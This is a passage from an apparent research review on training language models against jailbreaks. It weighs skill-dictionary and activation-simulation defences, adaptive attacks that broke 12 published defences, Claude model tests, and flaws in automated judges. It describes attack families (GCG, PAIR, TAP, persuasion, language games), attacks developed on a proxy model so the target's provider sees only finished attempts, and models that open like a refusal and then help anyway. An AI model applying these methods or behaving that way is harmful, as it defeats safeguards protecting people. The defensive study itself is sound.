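The model trained only on jailbreaks refused more than half of the harmless prompts that looked like them, yet it resisted jailbreaks from outside its training data no better than a model that had seen only plain requests. Adding the harmless lookalikes to training cut the success rate of outside jailbreaks from 44% to 16%, although none of the added examples was a refusal. Before that, the model could probably get every training example right by refusing a style of writing, but the lookalikes meant it had to find the harmful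 request underneath.

People often paste popular jailbreaks into chatbots, so the conversation logs probably exposed the model to some of the outside jailbreaks' tactics. Even so, the outside jailbreaks succeeded about eight times as often as test attacks from WildJailbreak.

### A dictionary of attack skills

A list of 5,700 tactics may contain far fewer basic ideas. Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) propose in *Adversarial Déjà Vu* that new jailbreaks mostly recombine skills from earlier ones. For example, the published attack methods PAP and AutoDAN-Turbo both disguise harmful requests as academic work.

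*Adversarial Déjà Vu* tested the idea by using an automated pipeline to extract 16,901 skills from 32 papers on attacks, published between November 2022 and November 2024. It compressed the skills from before 15 August 2024 into a dictionary of about 397 "primitives", then tried to rebuild the later skills from these. The project page gives a compression ratio of about 35 to one, which would mean roughly 13,900 earlier skills and about 3,000 later ones for the test.

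The method behind this is sparse dictionary learning. In its usual form, x is a list of numbers that represents the new item, and d₁, d₂ and so on are lists that represent the dictionary entries. The method looks for the weights w that minimise

‖x − (w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …)‖² + λ · (|w₁| + |w₂| + …).

The first part is the squared distance between the new item and its reconstruction. The second part penalises large weights, which pushes most of them to zero, so the reconstruction uses only a few entries. The number λ sets the strength of this penalty.

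In an invented example, three numbers describe how much a skill relies on false expertise, on fiction and on altered spelling. The dictionary has only two entries, "pose as an expert" at (1, 0, 0) and "set the request in a story" at (0, 1, 0). A later skill has the numbers (0.8, 0.4, 0.05). Ignoring the penalty, the best weights are 0.8 and 0.4, which give (0.8, 0.4, 0) and a squared error of 0.0025, so the two entries reproduce this skill almost completely. Another later skill, at (0.1, 0, 0.9), relies mostly on altered spelling. Its best reconstruction is (0.1, 0, 0), with a squared error of 0.81, so the dictionary can't reproduce most of it.

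Dabas and colleagues needed only five to seven primitives, on average, to reconstruct each later skill. The small number matters because combining hundreds of primitives could approximate almost any skill. They also found that reconstruction quality rose as they added more attacks to the dictionary and then levelled off, which they interpret as a sign that genuinely new ideas are becoming rarer.

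This is good evidence that attack papers reuse one another's techniques, but the later papers cover only about three months, and researchers tend to build on recent work. Language models also wrote the descriptions of the primitives, and describing a new trick in general terms makes it sound familiar. The evidence would be stronger if the same dictionary did badly at rebuilding ordinary writing techniques, since we learn little about jailbreaks from a dictionary that can rebuild anything.

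### Training on combinations

Dabas and colleagues then used the dictionary for defence. Their method, Adversarial Skill Compositional Training (ASCoT), applies several primitives to a harmful request and trains the model on many such combinations. Because the dictionary contains only skills from before the cutoff, later attacks can serve as a held-out test.

They report that the method made Llama 3.1 8B and Zephyr 7B substantially more resistant to unseen attacks than the baselines while keeping over-refusal low. They also compared their open model with two commercial reasoning models from 2025. It resisted most types of attack better than OpenAI's o4-mini and was competitive with Claude Sonnet 4, with similar rates of over-refusal. The commercial models differ from theirs in almost every respect, so this comparison can't show that the combinations caused the result. The comparison between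 defences applied to the same model is better evidence.

The improvement extended to jailbreaks that unfold over several turns, whereas the defenders that Liu and colleagues trained by self-play resisted single-message attacks much better than longer conversations. The multi-turn result does not necessarily show resistance to new types of attack, though. If some of the earlier papers described gradual escalation, the dictionary would contain it, and the multi-turn attacks would be new only in their details.

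A model's measured over-refusal rate also depends on which harmless prompts the test includes. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, the model trained only on jailbreaks refused 7% of plain harmless requests but 55% of harmless prompts styled like jailbreaks. For a model trained on combinations of skills, the most informative test would apply the same skills to harmless requests.

### Coverage or quantity

Dabas and colleagues claim that covering more skills, not just adding more data, is key to resisting new attacks. To support this, they would need to compare models trained on the same number of prompts but different numbers of primitives. For example, one model could train on 10,000 prompts built from 50 primitives and another on 10,000 built from all 397. If the second resists later attacks much better, and doubling the first model's prompts barely helps, then coverage matters more than the amount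 of data.

Even that result would have two possible explanations. The model may have learned something general about disguised requests, or the extra primitives may have made the training data more likely to contain something close to each test attack, so that fewer attacks were really new to the model. Either would be useful to a defender, but only a model that has learned something general will cope with a skill missing from the dictionary.

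*WildTeaming at Scale* emphasizes the quantity of training data. Adding 2,000 safety examples helped a lot, but the model needed up to 60,000 to score above 95% on a combined measure of resisting harmful prompts and answering harmless ones. Each additional jailbreak in that data used a new random selection of tactics, so coverage rose with quantity and the experiment can't separate their effects. The result therefore doesn't contradict Dabas and colleagues.

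An experiment by Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Beyond the Support*, is less encouraging about training on many attack types. They trained an existing defence, AlphaSteer, on a growing number of attack types and tested it on Mistral 7B. AlphaSteer pushes the model's activations towards refusal as the model answers, without changing its weights. The table shows how harmful the model's answers to PAIR attacks were, on a scale from 0 to 100.

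| Attack types in training | Harmfulness under PAIR |
|---|---|
| No defence | 62.9 |
| GCG | 38.5 |
| GCG, AutoDAN | 37.5 |
| GCG, AutoDAN, GPTFuzz | 35.7 |
| All six, including PAIR | 7.8 |

Training on GCG alone gave some protection against PAIR, and adding the next two attack types gave almost no more. Protection improved greatly only when the training data included PAIR itself. Three attack types are far fewer than 397 primitives, and a method that adjusts activations may generalise differently from fine-tuning. Still, the result shows that training on more kinds of attack doesn't always help against a new one.

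### Similar descriptions, different responses

Rebuilding the description of an attack doesn't show that a model will resist it, because the reconstruction only compares descriptions of skills and never involves the model under attack. Jailbreaks with the same description can have very different effects.

In language-game jailbreaks, for example, the user and the model communicate in text altered by some rule, as in Pig Latin. A study of these games at the ACL conference in 2026 found that safety training failed to carry over to unfamiliar formats. A single dictionary entry, such as "alter the text by a rule", could describe all such games and would then reconstruct a new one almost perfectly. But that shared description doesn't help a model that has learned to recognise harmful requests under one rule to recognise them under another.

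*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) reports that combining attack techniques raised the success rate against OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b from 14.3% to 71.4%. These rates equal one seventh and five sevenths, so the test may have been very small. If the effect is real, a model can resist each technique separately and still fail when they are combined. This is a reason to train on combinations, as Dabas and colleagues do, though a new combination of familiar techniques could still succeed.

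A more direct test would check whether the attacks that the dictionary reconstructs best also lose most of their success after training. If they do, the reconstruction score could help a developer predict which new jailbreaks a model will resist. If well-reconstructed attacks are as likely to succeed as poorly reconstructed ones, the dictionary is useful for organising attacks but a poor guide to safety.

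### More combinations than anyone can train on

A limited number of skills can produce an enormous number of attacks. For example, 397 primitives can form 78,606 pairs and more than ten million sets of three. *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem as a game and finds an advantage for the attacker.

In their model, the attacker has a harmful aim and disguises it with a combination of skills. The defender has a limited budget c to divide among all pairs of an aim and a combination, and one unit is enough to stop every attack of one such pair. The attacker knows where the defence is weakest and attacks there. The defender therefore gains nothing by protecting some combinations better than others and has to spread the budget evenly over all N of them. Dividing it among several aims doesn't help either, so the best plan is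 to protect only the most common aim, which has probability p. The attacker's success rate is then

1 − (c/N) · p.

If there are ten skills, the budget is 5, and the most common aim has a probability of 20%, an attacker using single skills succeeds 90% of the time. Using pairs of skills, of which there are 45, raises the rate to 97.8%. The rate approaches 100% as the number of skills grows.

The formula assumes that training against one combination gives no protection against the others. Dabas and colleagues dispute this assumption, and the result depends on it. Suppose the defender spends the same budget of 5 on a single aim. Without any carry-over, the defence stops 11% of attacks when there are 45 combinations and 0.006% when there are 78,606. If effort spent on one combination also gives a tenth as much protection against every other, the defence stops 60% of attacks with 45 combinations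 and 50% with 78,606. Even weak carry-over therefore keeps protection from falling to almost nothing as the number of combinations grows, provided it reaches all of them.

In an appendix, Wu and colleagues allow training on one combination to give limited protection against others. They cap the total protection against each combination that training on all of them can provide, and say this rules out a defence that covers everything after training on one attack. The cap as written doesn't rule that out, because it doesn't limit how many combinations a single training attack can protect against. They also show that attackers eventually stop gaining from additional skills, which follows from a separate assumption that a heavily disguised request gets a less useful answer.

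In Wu and colleagues' experiments, attackers did better with more skills to choose from. On GPT-3.5, with a filter checking prompts and answers, 20% of prompts got past the filter and drew at least slightly helpful answers when the attacker could choose from two skills. The share was 31% with five skills and 45% with ten. Using two skills in each prompt raised it only to 50%. An attacker who can pick the most effective skill from a longer list will do better whether or not the formula holds, so these results don't establish it. They also didn't test a model trained on combinations of skills, so it's unclear how far such training carries over.

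The ICML version, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Attacks on Large Language Models via Compositional Skills*, concludes that attackers can often create many more combinations than defenders can realistically monitor. This is true, but a defender doesn't have to monitor each combination if the model has learned to recognise the requests they disguise.

Wu and colleagues propose instead to mislead the attacker about where the defence is weak. A model could appear to comply with requests in certain disguises while giving useless answers, so that attackers concentrate on those disguises. In theory this removes N from the formula. In their main experiment, the approach cut the attack's success by 40% to 71% on four models. But they forced the attacker to use the combinations that the defence handled best, so the experiment tested how much a successful deception would help, not whether attackers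 would be deceived.

### A defence that trains on no jailbreaks

A developer who can't collect every attack might instead simulate what attacks do inside the model. Chen and colleagues built a defence this way without any jailbreak prompts, using 1,000 harmful requests, 500 ordinary harmless prompts and 500 harmless questions that sound dangerous.

Their method starts with the activations h that a model produces when it refuses a plain harmful request. It then searches for directions v that cause large and consistent changes later in the model when added to those activations:

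simulated activations = h + R · v,

where R sets the size of the change. The search also favours directions that differ from one another. Nothing tells it to look for jailbreaks, but many of the directions act like one. On Mistral, an average of 267 out of 512 directions made the model answer a given harmful request. On Llama 3 the average was 148.

A small network then learns to push these simulated activations back towards refusal and to leave the activations of harmless prompts alone. The two steps alternate, so each new search targets simulated jailbreaks that the network can't yet correct. After training, the network adjusts the model's activations while the model answers. CAT and ReFAT also train on altered internal states instead of jailbreak prompts, but they change the model itself.

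Chen and colleagues tested the defence on six types of jailbreak. Each cell in the table gives the average harmfulness of the answers, from 0 to 100, followed by the percentage of harmless but dangerous-sounding questions that the model refused. Latent adversarial training is another method that perturbs activations during training.

| Defence | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
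| None | 14.9, 7.4 | 59.7, 1.7 | 33.3, 4.6 |
| Circuit breakers | 3.9, 49.0 | 5.4, 83.3 | 5.7, 35.5 |
| Latent adversarial training | 5.1, 38.4 | 6.7, 32.3 | 5.8, 28.3 |
| AlphaSteer | 5.4, 24.4 | 5.9, 25.6 | 4.5, 25.5 |
| Simulated activations | 4.0, 16.6 | 5.3, 20.7 | 4.5, 23.3 |

The comparison with AlphaSteer is the most direct evidence on whether a defence needs attack data. On Mistral, AlphaSteer was trained on all six types of jailbreak in the test, while the new defence was trained on none. The new defence did slightly better and refused fewer harmless questions, so a developer could do without jailbreak prompts for these attacks. However, the two methods also differ in how they adjust activations, so training a version of the new network on real jailbreaks would show more clearly what such data add.

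After training with this defence, Mistral refused 20.7% of the harmless questions, up from 1.7%, though the other defences led to even more refusals. The rate may be higher on other harmless questions, because the training included questions from the same collection as the test. General abilities declined less. The largest drop on a test of knowledge or mathematics was four percentage points, on Qwen.

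Chen and colleagues also ran GCG directly against the defended Mistral. Its harmfulness score under GCG rose from 7.1 to 12.6, and to 15.5 when the search also used the defence's network. Both scores are well below the undefended model's 63.3.

Chen and colleagues also attribute the defence's breadth to coverage, but of internal states instead of described skills. They measured how closely the best-matching simulated activations resembled those that real jailbreaks produce. As the resemblance grew during training, the answers became less harmful. When they restricted the search to states that make the model open with a fixed agreeing phrase, the resemblance stopped improving early for most attack types and the defence was weaker. Resemblance and harmfulness both change as training goes on, so the correlation is weak evidence that one causes the other, and Chen and colleagues don't present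 it as proof. But the comparison with the restricted search suggests that variety in the simulated states matters.

Internal coverage is closer to what a defender needs than a dictionary of descriptions, because it concerns how the model responds. Training on one language game should help with another if both put the model into similar internal states, even if the games look different. A shared description won't make up for a difference in internal states.

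Developers still need real attacks to check whether simulated ones resemble them. The six attack types that Chen and colleagues used all date from 2022 or 2023, and none is a language game or a conversation that escalates over many turns. Those two would be a harder test of whether a model can learn to resist new jailbreaks without training on any.

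## How hardened models fare against attackers who adapt

Most tests of the defences in the last two sections used either attacks older than the defence or an unmodified general method, such as GCG, run on the defended model. Both kinds of test can miss weaknesses that a determined attacker would find by studying the finished defence.

Let s(a) be the probability that a prompt a gets a harmful answer from the defended model. A test on a fixed collection of attacks measures

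the average of s(a) over the collection,

but an attacker who adapts is looking for

the largest s(a) over every prompt they could write.

A model can refuse every jailbreak in a fixed test and still almost always fail against an attacker who keeps trying. Suppose a developer collects 500 jailbreaks and trains a model until it refuses them all. If 1% of other disguised prompts still work, an attacker who tries new ones at random has a 95% chance of finding one within 300 attempts. An attacker who learns from each refusal will probably need fewer. Training the model on the newly found prompts doesn't help much unless it also makes the model more resistant to prompts nobody has found yet.

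### Twelve defences tested again

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) adapted attacks to each of 12 defences. Most of the defences' developers had reported that almost no attacks worked. The table gives the success rates of the adapted attacks.

| Type of defence | Defences | Later success rate |
|---|---|---|
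| Extra or reworded instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | 95% or more |
| Training the model on attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | Every case tried |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | 90% or more |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Check that the attacker doesn't know about | Data Sentinel | Over 80% |
| | MELON | 95% |

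Nasr and colleagues used each defence's own test where they could, and those tests differ in difficulty, so the rates can't be used to rank the defences. In StruQ's test, for example, the attacker only had to make the model print a particular word.

Three of the 12 defences train the protected model on attacks. Circuit Breakers targets jailbreaks, and the other two target prompt injection. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that a fixed set of attacks against AI agents succeeded 2% of the time, but the adaptive attack reached 96% in the same kind of test.

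AmpleGCG-Plus failed on all 100 of its test requests against the Circuit Breakers defence. Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an attacker directly against the defended model, and it succeeded on 100% of HarmBench requests. The two tests used different requests and perhaps different base models, but the main difference is probably that AmpleGCG-Plus had never trained against the defended model.

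Nasr and colleagues also report how many queries their automated search needed to attack agents. MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B, so the first two rows of the table below compare a model before and after hardening. None of the four models had any further defence.

| Model | Success of one fixed attack | Success of adaptive search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
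| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |

Judged by the fixed attack alone, MetaSecAlign looks seven times as safe as the model it came from, and GPT-5 Mini looks perfectly safe. But the search allowed up to 800 queries per scenario, so part of the rise in success rate comes from having more attempts. If every query had the same chance of success, a median of 37 queries would imply a chance of about 2% per query, which is lower than the fixed attack's 5% success rate. The search needed many different attempts, but they didn't have to be individually stronger than the fixed attack.

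Making the same number of varied attempts without feedback would show how much the feedback added. Results against the MELON defence give a partial answer. The search succeeded in 76% of scenarios when the attacker didn't know how MELON worked and in 95% when the attacker had a full description of it, so most of the successes didn't depend on knowing the design.

People did even better than the automated search in a competition that Nasr and colleagues ran with more than 500 participants. In the 29 scenarios used to test both, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. This compares hundreds of people with a single run of the search, but the best individual who tried all 29 also beat it, at 75%, so a defence that survives an automated adaptive attack may still fail against people.

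Nasr and colleagues attribute the failure of the three trained defences to training against fixed or weak attacks. They note that in image recognition, adversarial training held up only when it searched for new attacks during training, and then only against the kinds of attack included in the search. R2D2, CAT and OpenAI's self-play all search during training, but none of them was among the 12 defences tested, so the results don't show that those methods fail as badly. However, between 11% and almost 50% of the indirect injections that OpenAI held out of training still worked against GPT-5.6.

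### Three Claude models under the same attacks

Far more safety work has gone into current commercial models than into most of the defences above. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three of Anthropic's Claude models: Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Franco, who heads the AI Security Lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence in Turin, had no connection with Anthropic. The study used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, and an open model without safeguards wrote the attacks.

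Two of the four attack families, PAIR and TAP, adapt to the target's answers. TAP tries several rewordings at once and continues with the most promising. PAP makes a single attempt at persuasion, without feedback. The fourth family applies fixed disguises such as encodings and stock role-play. Only TAP and PAP were run on all three models. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
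|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.52 | 5.02 | 8.75 |
| PAP | 3.00 | 0.42 | 7.63 |
| TAP and PAP together | 5.76 | 2.72 | 8.19 |
| PAIR, on some of the requests | 7.66 | 4.70 | – |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17 | 0.04 | – |

Franco had a model flag possible successes during the attack. Five newer models from five companies then checked each flagged answer, which counted as a success only if at least four rated it harmful. One of the five, Gemini 3.8 Flash, rated only 20% of flagged answers harmful, while the others did so for 58% to 67%. In practice, an answer usually counted only if all four of the others rated it harmful.

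The fixed disguises almost never worked. Each request had six of them, so the 80 successes against Opus 4.8 covered at most about 1% of requests, while TAP succeeded on 8.5%. A developer who tested only with fixed disguises would have missed nearly all the successful attacks.

Franco concludes that adaptive attacks dominate, which holds for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 but not for Fable 5.1. Against Fable 5.1, one persuasive message did almost as well as a whole tree search. Even with TAP, about half of the successes against the two Fable models came at the first step, when the attacker had few refusals to learn from. It may be better to classify attacks by whether they use disguises that are already public, which developers can easily include in training, or prompts that a capable model writes anew for each request.

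### What differs between versions

The table shows better results for Fable 5 than for Opus 4.8, and worse results for Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5. These differences are too large to be chance, but they have several possible causes, so they don't necessarily mean that the models improved and then got worse.

The models also differed in how often they replied at all. Opus 4.8 replied to 91% of the TAP and PAP attempts, Fable 5.1 to 76% and Fable 5 to 56%. An empty reply can't count as harmful. Among attempts that drew a reply, TAP succeeded 10.1% of the time on Opus 4.8, 9.7% on Fable 5 and 12.1% on Fable 5.1, so most of Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 against this attack disappears. The advantage remains against PAP, the persuasion attack, where the rates were 3.1%, 0.7% and 9.5%. All 7,826 requests were harmful, so the study can't show whether Fable 5 also returns empty replies more often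 when the request is harmless.

Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the others and also used a newer model to write the attacks. He argues that a stronger attacker should have raised success rates everywhere, whereas TAP's success rate on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% on Fable 5 to 5.5% on Fable 5.1. The change of attacker is therefore unlikely to explain all the differences in the results. But a better writer might help most with PAP, which depends on a single message, and the two Fable models differ most on PAP. Franco considers the direction of the difference more reliable than its size, and says that running the newer attacker on Fable 5 would settle the question.

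As with GPT-5.6, even a perfectly matched comparison couldn't show that adversarial training caused the result, because the study has no copy of any model trained without attacks. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) show in *Risk Under Pressure* how much other training can matter. They attacked four versions of Tulu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The table gives the percentage of HarmBench requests that each attack unlocked within ten steps. The templates are fixed disguises, picked at random.

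| Stage just completed | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Imitation of example answers | 31 | 42 | 50 |
| Preference optimisation (DPO) | 52 | 75 | 67 |
| Reinforcement learning with checkable answers | 54 | 79 | 90 |

The model was safest after the first round of fine-tuning, and each later stage undid some of the protection. The last stage, reinforcement learning, alone raised the templates' success rate by 23 percentage points. If a developer had first added adversarial training that lowered this rate by 15 points, the released model would still look worse than the model from the previous stage, even though the adversarial training had worked.

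Ehghaghi and colleagues made a more informative comparison, between Qwen3-4B and a version of it with additional reinforcement learning for safety, which used adversarial prompts in ordinary language. The success rate of PAIR, which also writes ordinary language, fell from 98% to 75%. The templates' success rate hardly changed, from 86% to 83%, but that of GCG, which adds unreadable suffixes, rose from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that these suffixes were too unlike the training prompts. That could explain why the model didn't become more resistant to GCG, but not why it became more vulnerable. A single pair of models also can't show whether this is common.

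### When the judge is wrong

All these rates depend on automated judges. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared such judges with human reviewers under conditions close to a real attack study. The researchers attacked four open models with five methods, including GCG, PAIR and plain repetition of the request, and collected answers that one judge had flagged as harmful. People then reviewed 6,642 of these answers and found 1,437 harmful, or about 22% (the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers).

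Four other judges then rated a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers for every combination of model and attack. On average, the judges were only slightly more accurate than guessing, which would be right half the time. Their accuracy varied with the attack, the model and the topic. Earlier validations had found much closer agreement between judges and people, but on answers that were easier to judge or more like the judges' training data.

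The researchers left out every answer that the first judge had called safe, so this result doesn't mean that judges are wrong about half of all answers. The exclusion removed the plain refusals that any judge gets right, but it also kept the researchers from counting jailbreaks that the first judge had missed. Mistakes on flagged answers still matter most, because those answers determine an attack success rate.

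The researchers propose a simple correction:

corrected success rate = reported success rate × share of flagged answers that are really harmful.

Suppose one attack generator reports an 80% success rate on new requests and a rival reports 50%. If a quarter of the first generator's flagged answers are harmful, and four fifths of the second's, the corrected rates are 20% and 40%. The first generator seemed to work on more requests only because the judge flagged so many of its harmless answers. In one of the study's comparisons, Best-of-N, which makes up to 10,000 slightly altered attempts per request, went from the highest reported success rate to the lowest after correction. The correction is rough because it assumes each request has only one flagged answer. When a request has several, the chance that at least one is harmful is higher, so the researchers recommend collecting more than one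 flagged answer before counting a success.

Judge errors can also make a defence look broader than it is. Suppose a held-out persuasion attack gets harmful answers to 40 of 100 requests, both before and after the model is trained on suffixes. Before training, the judge recognises all 40. Afterwards, the model opens each answer with an apology and then helps anyway, and the judge recognises only ten. The measured success rate falls from 40% to 10%, and the developer reports that training on suffixes protects against persuasion. About a fifth of the confirmed successes Franco read were answers of this kind, which opened like a refusal, or in a defensive or educational tone, and then supplied what the attacker wanted.

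In a small 2026 study, a scoring error made one version of a model look much easier to jailbreak than another. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, put 250 prompts to each of seven open models. A judge that looked for refusal phrases found that attacks succeeded on 16.8% of prompts to Llama 3 8B and 40.8% to Llama 3.1 8B. When a language model judged the content instead, the rates were 17.2% and 18.4%. The phrase list contained only straight apostrophes, so the first judge counted at least 49 of Llama 3.1's refusals as successes because they used curly ones. This accounts for about 20 of the 24 percentage points between the versions. Niloy and Rahaman have not yet validated the second judge against people, and in a preliminary check a non-expert found much lower rates of harm. The study is therefore better evidence that the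 gap was false than that the true rates are 17% or 18%.

Using several judges does not always prevent wrong verdicts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests that its judges got wrong almost unanimously. Its judges were older and more specialised than the five that Franco used, so the problem may be smaller in his study, but nobody has checked a large sample of his judges' verdicts by hand. Some of his findings also depend on how many judges must agree. Fable 5 had the lowest success rate at every threshold, but Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 4.8 when at least three judges had to agree and slightly better when one or two were enough.

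The panel also couldn't identify successes that were never flagged. For TAP against Fable 5.1, the attacker model did the flagging, and the panel confirmed 94% of the flagged successes, compared with 54% to 60% for the other two models. The attacker may have flagged more strictly against Fable 5.1, in which case the study missed more successes against it than against the others.

### When attacks cost different amounts

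A success rate within ten attempts treats all attempts as equally expensive. Ehghaghi and colleagues instead count the arithmetic operations that an attack requires. Running a model on some text takes roughly

2 × number of parameters × number of tokens

operations. A model with 7 billion parameters needs about 3.5 trillion to process 250 tokens. A template attack runs the target once per step, while GCG runs it more than a hundred times to compare candidate suffixes. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B. The last column is the average computation per request by the time the attack has succeeded on half of the requests.

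| Attack | Success within ten steps | Operations, in trillions |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 73% | 400 |
| PAIR | 97% | 39 |
| Templates | 94% | 23 |

GCG looks only moderately worse than the templates if one counts steps, but it costs about 17 times as much. (Fixed disguises also still worked very well on this small open model, although Franco found them nearly useless against Claude.)

Such differences can make protection look broader than it is. Suppose a developer trains this model on role-play prompts and uses GCG as the held-out attack. If GCG's success within ten steps falls from 73% to 40%, the protection seems to extend to a new type of attack, but an attacker who was already using the templates, which take less compute, would notice no difference.

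The same kind of measurement can also hide a gain in robustness. If PAIR succeeds on 97% of requests both before and after training but needs ten times as much computation afterwards, the success rate shows no improvement. Likewise, AmpleGCG's near-perfect scores after 200 attempts would not show that a defence had tripled the number of attempts the attack needed.

Counting an attack's operations can also mislead. GCG needed 20 times as many operations to succeed on half of the requests against the 7B version of Qwen2.5 as against the smallest version tested. But the larger model has about 14 times as many parameters, so each step takes about 14 times as many operations. Most of the increase therefore comes from the model's size, and the attack needed only slightly more steps. Operation counts also exclude an attacker's time, skill and risk of getting caught.

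Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that real attackers have limited budgets, so a defence that makes attacks expensive enough could protect people as well as one that makes them fail. Much of computer security works this way. An attacker could in principle guess any encryption key, but guessing would take too long. On this view, a defence can still be useful even if attacks succeed 96% of the time after a long search, and perfect robustness is the wrong goal.

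The argument is sound, but the published increases in attacker effort are small. MetaSecAlign raised the median number of queries from 14 to 37, which an automated attacker can make very quickly. Nasr and colleagues accept that computational difficulty can be real protection, but they don't think a few days of computing time is enough to count. An attacker will also choose the working method that needs the least computation. For Qwen3-4B that was the templates, and safety training raised the computation they needed by only about 16%, from 21 to 25 trillion operations. In the safety-trained model, the computation needed also varied about fivefold between kinds of request, with harassment among those that needed the most and cybercrime among those that needed the least.

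A modest increase in the number of attempts an attacker needs helps more when each failure carries a risk. Suppose a provider monitors its service and each failed attempt has a 5% chance of getting the attacker's account suspended. An attacker who needs 14 attempts has about a 51% chance of avoiding suspension through the first 13 failures, while one who needs 37 has only a 16% chance of avoiding it through 36. Hardening the model and watching for repeated attempts therefore strengthen each other, even if neither alone would stop a patient attacker.

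The attacker can avoid much of that risk by developing the attack on another model. Ehghaghi and colleagues developed suffixes on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and tried them on Qwen3-8B, a larger model from the next generation. The suffixes worked on 15% of requests, including any that the model would have answered without them. Searching longer on the small model soon stopped helping, and the rate stayed well below half. But because the search didn't use the target model, its provider would have seen only the finished attempts.
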